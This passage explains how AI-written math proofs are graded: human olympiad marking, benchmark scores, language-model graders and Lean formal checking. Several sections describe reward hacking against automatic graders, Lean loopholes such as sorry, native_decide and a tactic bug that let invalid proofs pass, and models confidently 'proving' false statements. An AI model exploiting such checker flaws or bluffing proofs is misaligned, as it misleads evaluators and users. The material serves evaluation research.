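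A grader can also point to the right step for the wrong reason. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly flagged the second step of a solution to a handshake problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the model also produced a correction that led to a valid solution.

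## Proof problems marked by people

Most of the problems so far require a final answer, and a grader then has to check whether the reasoning supports it. In a proof problem, the solver is graded on the reasoning itself. The question usually states the conclusion or makes it easy to guess, so reaching it earns little or no credit.

One example comes from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The task is to prove that

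√a + √b + √c ≥ 3√3(ab + bc + ca)

for all positive a, b and c that add up to 1. A final-answer version could ask for the largest number that can replace 3√3, which a model could find by trying a = b = c = 1/3. The proof version gives that number away. Although this is among the easiest types of competition inequality, none of the models that Luong and colleagues tested earned even partial credit.

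Other proof problems do have an answer to find. In one, the task is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found a = 5 and b = 0, and stated that g(x) = 5x was the only solution. The answer is right, but an olympiad marker would give little or no credit, because o3 never ruled out functions whose graphs are not straight lines.

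A model can still get undeserved credit if the marker misses an error. It can also earn full marks by reproducing a published proof from memory, which is valid reasoning but poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

### How olympiad marking works

The IMO has six problems worth 7 points each. Markers grade each problem using a scheme that lists the partial results that earn points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote such schemes for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Problem 1 of that contest is to prove that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd n.

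| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit, using rounding down and remainders | 1 |
| Reverse the order of those two operations, which makes the formula easy to bound | 3 |
| Prove the bound | 2 |
| Choose a large enough n, after proving that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

When a valid proof takes an approach that the marking scheme doesn't cover, the markers award points as they see fit. Luong and colleagues write that solutions rarely fall completely outside a scheme, although most schemes include only the one or two most common approaches.

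Marking on a scale also reduces the effect of disagreements about detail. Whether a claim needs more justification is partly a matter of taste, and two markers who disagree about it may differ by one point, rather than one passing the proof and the other failing it. Most olympiad solutions still score near one end of the scale, with 5 to 7 points for an essentially correct proof and 0 to 2 for an unsolved problem. The general guide for IMO-ProofBench therefore describes only four marks: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for none, although its human markers could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

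Petrov and colleagues also followed the IMO by having two people mark each solution independently. All four markers had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one, and each marked three of the six problems.

### Average scores and fully correct proofs

The share of proofs that earn full marks is a strict joint metric, because a proof earns full marks only if it reaches the conclusion by valid and complete reasoning. Most reports of olympiad results instead give the average score, in points or as a percentage of the maximum. This average is not strict, because it includes credit for incomplete proofs.

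The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models each attempt six problems.

| | Marks out of 7 | Average score | At least 5 points | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 7, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Model B | 7, 6, 6, 2, 2, 1 | 57% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Model B has the higher average, but Model A has three times as many fully correct proofs. Model B gains 5 points from problems it did not solve and loses only 2 for the flaws in its nearly correct proofs. If a proof needs only 5 points to count as correct, the models tie.

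The average score can't be lower than the share of solutions that earn full marks, and for weak models it can be several times higher. The seven lowest-scoring models in *Proof or Bluff?* averaged 3.6% of the available points, but only one of their 168 solutions (0.6%) earned full marks.

Counting only full marks has drawbacks too. A proof that omits one easy case scores the same as a blank page, and a marker who deducts a single point for style can change the result. If a benchmark publishes the mark for every solution, readers can calculate both measures.

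### Olympiad scores in 2025

Petrov and colleagues first tested models within hours of the release of the 2025 USAMO problems, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. They later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. The markers saw the finished solutions but not the models' preliminary reasoning.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored highest, with 12.6 out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and no other model scored more than 2.0. These models were already close to top human competitors in contests with numerical answers.

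In Problem 5, for example, the answer is much easier to find than the proof. The problem asks for which positive integers k the average of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients (n choose 0) to (n choose n) is a whole number for every n. At n = 2 the average is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even, so the correct answer, all even k, is easy to guess. Proving that every even k works for every n is hard, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

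On the same problem, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify but then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models trained in different ways. The models also almost never admitted that they could not solve a problem. The markers noted only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

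Luong and colleagues had experts mark solutions to a wider range of problems, collected in IMO-ProofBench. Half of the benchmark is a basic set, mostly reworded versions of existing problems. The advanced half has 18 new problems by IMO medallists, six altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and all six problems from the 2025 USAMO. All the scores are averages.

| Model | Basic | Advanced | New problems only | USAMO 2025 only |
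|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | not tested | 23.3% | 11.1% | 76.2% |
| o3 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.0% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Grok 4 Heavy did far better on the USAMO problems, whose solutions were public by then, than on the new ones. Luong and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Greater difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, because GPT-5 and Deep Think did not do much worse on the new problems. Grok failed to respond to three of the new problems, which were scored as zero, but excluding them would raise its score on the new set only to about 13%. Some of the difference could still be chance, since there were only six USAMO problems.

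Google DeepMind built this benchmark and used it while developing Deep Think, which may partly explain the model's lead over its competitors. The version in the table also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems there and scored 35 out of 42. The IMO's president says in Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* that the markers found most of the solutions easy to follow. None of the publicly available models that Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested on the same problems in *MathArena* reached 40%.

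### The Open Proof Corpus

These scores don't measure how often a right answer comes with a valid proof, because the models wrote proofs for one set of problems and gave short answers to another. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Open Proof Corpus* by using the same problems for both answers and proofs. The corpus has 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems from school and university competitions. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs over four weeks.

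The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect instead of scoring it out of 7, and a proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 points. The instructions specify which omissions this allows.

| Still correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|
| A small slip in calculation that is easy to fix | A step called trivial when the reason is not obvious |
| A missing special case that is easy to settle | Heavy algebra left out, even if the proof describes the method |
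| A skipped step that follows with little work | A general rule taken from a pattern without proof |
| A well-known theorem cited without proof | A theorem that a quick search can't find |

The prompt told the models not to skip steps, so the judges assumed that a model did not know how to prove any step it called trivial. These rules make the label a joint metric, but a slightly lenient one. For example, dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero would often pass, although it belongs to the most common kind of flaw in Mang and colleagues' taxonomy.

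Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of proofs. Abstaining avoids forced guesses, but it may remove convoluted proofs that are more likely to be wrong, which would make the models look slightly better. Of the models' more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

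#### Right answers with and without valid proofs

To compare answers with proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues used 112 final-answer problems from 2025 competitions. They kept only solutions with the right answer, and the judges then decided whether the reasoning proved it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy when only the answer counted. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, apparently to 59.5%. The paper describes that figure as the share of o3's answers with a correct proof, but it fits the reported drop better as a share of all the problems. If so, about two thirds of o3's correct answers had valid proofs.

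The best model in each of the four competitions gave valid proofs for 92.6% to 100% of its right answers, far above the best result in Mahdavi and colleagues' study, 14.3%. That study used harder problems and older models, and it did not accept proofs worth 5 points. For the best models of mid-2025, right answers with invalid proofs were already uncommon on ordinary competition problems, at least when proofs worth 5 points counted as valid.

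#### How often the judges disagreed

Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904.

This gives p of about 5%. Most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, but if both judges overlook the same error, they are counted as agreeing. The true error rate may therefore be higher than 5%, and most of the additional errors would be invalid proofs that the judges accepted.

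### Scores in 2026

The results from 2025 are now badly out of date. MathArena began as a benchmark of recent competitions and has become a platform for continually testing new models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports the platform's results up to May 2026. The table includes the 2026 USAMO and BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models refuse to prove false statements.

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
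|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |

A year earlier, the best model released before the competition had scored just under 5% on the USAMO. Models have also improved on other contests. On the 2025 Putnam, a university competition, the official markers gave 86% to an open DeepSeek model that repeatedly checked and revised its work. That score would have placed it among the top three human participants.

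The USAMO figures are averages, but they limit how many proofs could have been fully correct. Each model wrote four solutions to each of six problems, for a maximum of 168 points. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points, so between 21 and 23 of its 24 proofs earned full marks. GPT-5.4 lost 8, so between 16 and 22 of its proofs did. Although it averaged 95.2%, as few as 67% of its proofs may have earned full marks.

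Two models earned perfect scores at the IMO in July 2026, so their average score and their share of problems with full marks were both 100%. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced 42 points out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) also reports the result for Xiaohongshu, which owns the social network RedNote. The organizers marked both sets of solutions. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI agents had marked those, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

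#### Has the gap between answers and proofs narrowed?

The gap between answer scores and proof scores on olympiad problems has narrowed a great deal for the strongest models. In early 2025, models that did very well on numerical answers scored almost nothing on proofs. GPT-5.5 does very well on both. Its higher proof score doesn't mean that proofs are easier for it than answers, because the two columns cover different problems and the final-answer set includes some chosen because earlier models had failed them. But a model that gets full marks on at least 21 of 24 olympiad proofs can't be relying much on lucky answers for problems of that kind.

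Other models still have a gap between their final-answer and proof scores. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than DeepSeek-v4-Pro on final answers but scored 14 points lower on proofs. The six models' scores are within 20 points of each other on final answers but span 51 points on proofs, so final-answer scores alone understate how much the models differ.

A model given a proof problem can also assume that the statement is true. BrokenArXiv removes this help by taking a result from a recent research paper, changing it so that it contradicts the original, and asking for a proof. A model gets full credit if it points out that the statement is false or says that it can't prove it. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the USAMO but 37.7% on BrokenArXiv. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of the problems, which are research-level, but a model that recognized its own failed proofs could still have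 scored well by saying so.

### What a few problems can establish

Each of the six problems accounts for almost 17 percentage points of the score. Running a model four times shows how consistent it is on those problems but adds no new ones. When Petrov and colleagues tested which differences in rank could be due to chance, they could separate the top four models from most of the rest but could not rank those four. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses its proof competitions to follow the field's progress and warns against using them to compare individual models.

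Even a perfect score on six problems leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a model that solves 61% of such problems has about a 5% chance of solving all six. The choice of problems also matters. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the 2025 contest had five fairly easy problems by IMO standards and one very hard one. Solving the five and failing the sixth gave little information about how well the models could handle problems of intermediate difficulty.

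More problems would help, but people have to mark the solutions. Computing CoT-Pass@K with 1,024 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems could require marking up to 30,720 solutions. That is about six times the size of the Open Proof Corpus, which took thirteen judges four weeks to mark.

Older problems are plentiful, but models may have seen their solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' results on famous contests, such as the USAMO, with their results on lesser-known ones, whose problems often had to be translated. The models did worse on the famous contests, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for their success. But those contests are also harder, so the comparison can't show how much memorization helped. New problems stay unseen only until someone publishes them, and Luong and colleagues expect IMO-ProofBench to end up in training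 data.

Human markers now often use models to save time. For most of the Open Proof Corpus, the judges saw a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change noticeably after they began seeing the lists, which is some evidence that the lists did not sway them. For the 2026 USAMO, three models marked every solution and people then reviewed the marks. On the two geometry problems, where solutions often ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the models had found every flaw. An error that all three models missed there would have lost no marks, which could have raised the top scores slightly.

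*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) limits human marking even further. It tests a procedure for solving olympiad problems with existing models. Experts marked IMO-ProofBench solutions from one full run for each of two Gemini models, without knowing where the solutions came from. The procedure came second only to an unreleased Google DeepMind system. An automatic grader produced most of the paper's other scores.

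## Automatic graders for written proofs

People can't mark the thousands of proofs that a large evaluation or training run produces, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. The grader reads the problem and the proof, often with a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. It returns a written assessment and a score, usually from 0 to 7.

### How a grader reaches a score

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs and published their grader prompts and some marking schemes. One of their problems is to prove that a certain sequence eventually becomes periodic. The sequence starts at 1, and each later term is a fixed natural number c plus the number of divisors of the previous term.

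A positive integer m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, so after any term up to 2c + 2, the next term is also at most 2c + 2. The sequence therefore takes only finitely many values, and one of them must occur twice. Each term depends only on the previous one, so the terms repeat from there.

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| State the bound on the number of divisors | 1 |
| Use it to show that the sequence is bounded | 4 |
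| Show that a value repeats and that this makes the sequence periodic | 2 |

The grader is prompted to match the proof to these parts, award points only for claims that the proof justifies, apply any deductions, list the errors and add up the score. The scheme also lists arguments that earn nothing. One is that the sequence is bounded because a number m has fewer than m divisors, but that fact alone would still allow the terms to grow by almost c each time. A proof that uses this argument and then correctly deduces periodicity looks complete and reaches a true conclusion, but it earns no points for boundedness.

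Language models usually write the marking schemes too. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the ones for *QED-Nano*.

### What each input adds

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help an automatic grader. Their dataset, ProofBench (distinct from IMO-ProofBench), has 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

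The table gives each grader's average error, the mean distance in points between its marks and the experts'. The number in brackets is the bias, the mean of the signed errors, so a positive value means the grader marked too high on average.

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
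| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. Adding a reference solution to the scheme reduced the error only for o3, and it raised the average mark from all six graders that Ma and colleagues tested.

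Without the reference solution or grading scheme, the graders gave too many points, especially to bad proofs. o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem 7 points and called it essentially correct. When given both the solution and the scheme, it identified that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1 point.

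The marking scheme helps partly because the experts used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to the automatic graders'.

The best version, called ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both inputs and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.93.

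### Why a small average error can hide false approvals

A joint metric depends on which proofs get full marks, so a grader can distort it even with an average error below one point. Suppose that 10 of 100 proofs deserve 7 points and the other 90 deserve 0 or 1. A grader marks 90 proofs exactly right but gives 7 to ten polished proofs that deserve 1. Its average error is 0.6 points, but half of the proofs with full marks are flawed, and the share of proofs counted as correct rises from 10% to 20%.

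Average error also tends to fall when most proofs earn zero. ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 on a set of proofs by two small models, and about 70% of those proofs had earned zero. Giving every proof in that set a zero would have produced an average error of about 0.85, which is lower than ProofGrader's 0.93 on the main dataset.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested GPT-5 as a grader on two hard USAMO problems. (Their first author is not the Mahdavi of *Brains vs. Bytes*.) They gave it 24 proofs of each problem by gpt-oss-120b and asked which were correct. GPT-5's verdicts were right 85% of the time, but all seven proofs it approved had critical errors. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not solve the problem.

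A grader's approval is weaker evidence that a proof is valid when valid proofs are rare. If a grader approves 90% of valid proofs and 15% of flawed ones, and half of all proofs are valid, then 86% of the proofs it approves are valid. That share falls to 24% if one proof in 20 is valid, and to 6% if one in 100 is. The same grader's approvals can therefore be reliable on easy problems but mostly wrong on hard ones, where fewer proofs are valid.

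ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low, so its bias is close to zero. The proofs it overmarked often had a convincing structure. One by DeepSeek R1 relied on the false claim that a certain function is never negative. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit. It undermarked some valid proofs, including one in which R1 started with wrong equations, abandoned them and then solved the problem properly.

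Graders can also fail when the problem itself is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of graders on university-level proofs, includes some problems with false statements. In one case, human graders gave zero to submissions that "proved" a false statement in algebra, while the automatic graders gave those submissions credit. In another, Gemini 3 Pro deducted a tenth of the marks from a solution for dismissing the false premise.

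### Pass-or-fail verdicts

To measure agreement on which proofs are correct, Mahdavi and colleagues tested graders on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. Fewer than a fifth of the proofs were correct. The table gives precision (the share of approved proofs that were correct) and recall (the share of correct proofs that were approved), based on majority votes over five readings.

| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: precision | Qwen3-30B: recall | gpt-oss-120b: precision | gpt-oss-120b: recall |
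|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 100% | 42% | 95% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 23% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Strict olympiad | 58% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

The grading prompt alone could change a model's reported score more than fourfold. With the Open Proof Corpus prompt, gpt-oss-120b approved about 2.1 times as many proofs as were correct. With the strict prompt, which tells the grader to accept a proof only if it rigorously justifies every step, it approved about half as many as were correct.

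Mahdavi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. With that corpus's prompt, precision on the 204 proofs rose from 23% to 54%, and recall stayed high at 95%. They also tested the model on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions had the wrong answer and so certainly contained an error. Precision on this test rose only from 60% to 63%, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to notice missing justifications and other matters of style.

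Style can also predict human verdicts. On the Open Proof Corpus test set, a simple rule agreed with the human graders 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejects any proof of a problem that mentions a triangle, and approves the others only if they contain a row of three dashes. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections. A grader's accuracy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that it can follow a proof.

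Marking schemes improved graders' pass-or-fail verdicts less than their scores. On ProofBench, where marks of 6 or 7 counted as correct, a scheme raised gpt-oss-120b's precision from 74% to 80%, but on the 204 competition proofs, precision fell from 46% to 44%. This makes sense, since much of a marking scheme sets how many points an incomplete proof deserves.

Grading written proofs may not require larger models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched frontier models on pass-or-fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring unanimous approval improved precision, while majority voting improved recall.

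### Choosing the best of several proofs

A grader can also pick the best of several proofs of the same problem. This is easier than deciding whether a proof is correct, because a grader that overrates all the proofs equally still ranks them correctly. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked them all. The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that output only "correct" or "incorrect". Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

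These averages include partial credit. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof worth at least 6 points, so even a perfect grader could have found an essentially correct proof for only 48% of them.

The advantage of the 0-to-7 scale is also smaller than these results suggest. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 32 yes-or-no verdicts on each proof, which also produces a graded score, they found correct proofs about as often as with the 0-to-7 scale. The scale did better mainly at finding the best of the flawed proofs.

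Another method compares proofs two at a time. Comparing every pair among 16 proofs takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15. Neither comparing every pair nor scoring proofs individually was consistently better. Mahdavi and colleagues combined a knockout with scoring for large numbers of proofs. On one USAMO problem, a knockout reduced 256 proofs to 16, and the grader then judged each remaining proof 32 times. The final choice was correct in half of the runs, compared with none for a simpler selection method.

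### A test with planted errors in October 2026

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on flawed proofs that closely resemble valid ones. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions.

The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement between the experts was 0.76. Even with a reference solution and marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, a threshold used for automated scoring in education. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

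Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a method called MABGrader. The model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair these defences are. It gives more ratings to the marks whose defences it has rated fairest so far. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 readings with ProofGrader's prompt.

| Model | ProofGrader prompt: agreement | Bias | MABGrader: agreement | Bias |
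|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped three of the four models. Kimi K2.5's bias fell almost to zero while its agreement with the experts remained low, so bias is a poor measure on its own.

The test is small, and the experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time. The leading models of late 2026 may also do better than the four in the table, which are older or smaller. Still, the results suggest that graders do worse on nearly valid proofs than their average errors on mixed datasets imply.

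### When the grader supplies the training reward

Qu and colleagues used an automatic grader, gpt-oss-20b, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. They therefore judged graders by how well they reproduced these differences:

advantage = score − average score for that problem.

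If people give three proofs 0, 2 and 4 points and a grader gives them 2, 4 and 6, the grader's average error is 2 points. The advantages computed from its scores are still exactly right, because every score is too high by the same amount. Measuring the error in advantages therefore makes sense for training but not for evaluation, where two extra points would raise a 5 out of 7 to full marks.

Qu and colleagues compared five grading prompts on 438 human-marked solutions. The strict ProofBench prompt had the lowest error, at 1.21 points, while the other four ranged from 1.36 to 1.57. The flexible version of the same prompt, which had an error of 1.43, tells the grader not to deduct points for skipping a step in the marking scheme if the proof's method makes that step unnecessary. The strict version lacks this instruction, so it may penalize valid but unusual proofs.

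The model first learned to imitate a larger model's proofs and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its ProofBench score from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its IMO-ProofBench score only from 39.5% to 40.0%. The training grader used a ProofBench prompt and similar marking schemes, so the model may have partly learned what earns points under that system. But its score on a set of final-answer problems also rose, from 57.5% to 67.5%, which is harder to attribute to a quirk of the proof grader.

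### Separate graders and human checks

Using the same grader for training and evaluation can make a model seem to improve when it has only learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are valid and the grader wrongly approves another 10%. Training rewards both kinds. If training raises the share of wrongly approved proofs to 30% and leaves the share of valid proofs unchanged, the grader's approval rate will rise from 20% to 40%.

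A different grader can expose this only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, so it should preferably come from another model family. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and underscored o3's by 0.09, a gap of about 1.5 points in its own favour. The other two graders also scored Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, but by only about 0.7 points, so roughly half of the gap may be bias towards its own work. The o3 grader showed no such bias, although its marks were least accurate on its own proofs.

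Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their evaluation for a similar reason, because it had generated their synthetic training data. Qu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the grader in training and Gemini 3 Pro as the grader in evaluation. The two were only partly separate, since Gemini had also generated the marking schemes for training and supplied the reference marks for one of the tests used to choose the training grader.

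A bad marking scheme can mislead both graders. For one 2025 IMO problem, the ProofBench scheme gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which a human evaluator considered too trivial to deserve credit.

That evaluator, an experienced member of the team, checked a sample of the trained model's proofs and found no clear evidence that the model had learned to exploit the grader. The human and automatic marks mostly agreed, but Gemini gave 7 points to a proof for one 2025 IMO geometry problem, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof used D for both a point and the quantity γ² + Δ², and later treated D² as equal to that quantity. It also skipped long calculations.

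Human checks are least reliable on proofs like this, where automatic graders also most need checking. The human evaluator gave 7 points to another geometry proof full of coordinate calculations, but wrote that it was so complex that they had trusted the automatic grader.

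## Machine-checked formal proofs

A program can check a proof that is too long or complicated for a person to follow, if the proof is written in a formal language. Most AI benchmarks of this kind use Lean, which is both a language and the software that checks proofs written in it. A finished Lean proof contains every inference, down to the rules of logic, so nobody has to judge whether a step is convincing.

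### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. This one establishes that if a nonzero real number x satisfies x·x = 3·x, then x is 3:

```
theorem x_is_three (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≠ 0) (h : x * x = 3 * x) : x = 3 :=
  mul_right_cancel₀ hx h
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces x as a real number, labels the two assumptions hx and h, and ends with the conclusion, x = 3. The second line is the proof, which cites a cancellation theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Like other library theorems, it works like a function. It takes a proof that b ≠ 0 and a proof that a·b = c·b, and returns a proof that a = c. Here hx and h are the two inputs.

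A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts it only if hx and h are exactly the inputs the theorem requires and the output matches the conclusion.

If a model divided by x without considering zero, its Lean proof would have to cite the cancellation theorem without hx, and the kernel would reject the proof because an input is missing. If the statement also left out hx, no valid proof would exist, since x = 0 satisfies the equation too. The flawed rhombus solution would fail in the same way. Its second step needs a proof that ABCD is a square, and none exists because the problem allows rhombi that aren't squares.

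Missing steps, which language model judges often overlook, fail as well, because the kernel does not fill gaps.

Writing out every inference by hand would take too long, so Lean has tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof. For example, `norm_num` does numerical calculations and `nlinarith` searches for proofs of inequalities. The kernel normally checks what a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic can fail to find a proof but can't make an invalid one pass.

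### Pass@k with one check

For formal proofs, pass@k is the probability that Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. The usual formula applies, with C as the number of accepted proofs among G attempts. CoT-Pass@K also uses D, the number of right answers with valid reasoning. Every accepted proof is a valid proof of the statement, so D equals C and the validity share is 100% by definition.

A large k is therefore much less of a problem than it is with a language model judge, whose occasional false approvals add up over many attempts. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however many attempts the model makes. A rare success is also more useful, because Lean can automatically find the one valid proof among 1,024 attempts. If a model instead gives only a number and is right once in 1,024 attempts, a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe.

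Loopholes in the checking software let invalid proofs receive credit. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a loophole, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

The value of k can also be misleading, because researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt. Many provers are now agents that call a language model thousands of times, breaking a theorem into smaller lemmas and trying again when Lean reports an error. Rute (2026) explains on a Lean discussion forum that some researchers write pass@64*1000 for 64 runs of 1,000 model calls each, while others count only the runs. As a result, Hilbert and Aleph Prover have very different values of k on the same leaderboard, despite similar methods and budgets. Cost or total tokens would be a fairer basis for comparison.

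### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Lean lets users leave a gap in an unfinished proof by writing `sorry`. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called sorryAx, and Lean's manual warns that this axiom can prove anything. The editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, but according to *The Lean Language Reference* the mark appears even if the proof cites an unfinished lemma.

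The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` is on the list, part of the proof is unfinished. Any other axiom is an assumption somebody added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

Benchmark files usually state each theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, which lets other code cite the theorem. A prover could then "prove" a problem by citing the problem itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) instead recommends the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it citable.

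Another tactic, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof through an axiom. This is fast, but the proof then depends on the whole Lean compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

Before version 4.20.0, Lean also had a bug that could let the tactic `apply?` report success even though the kernel had accepted no finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Three proofs hardly change a score, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model can learn to exploit such a bug more often.

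For this reason Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For high-stakes cases it recommends the tool comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement and not an altered one. Users still have to rely on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and the isolated environment, and on the trusted person having written the right statement.

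### When the statement doesn't match the problem

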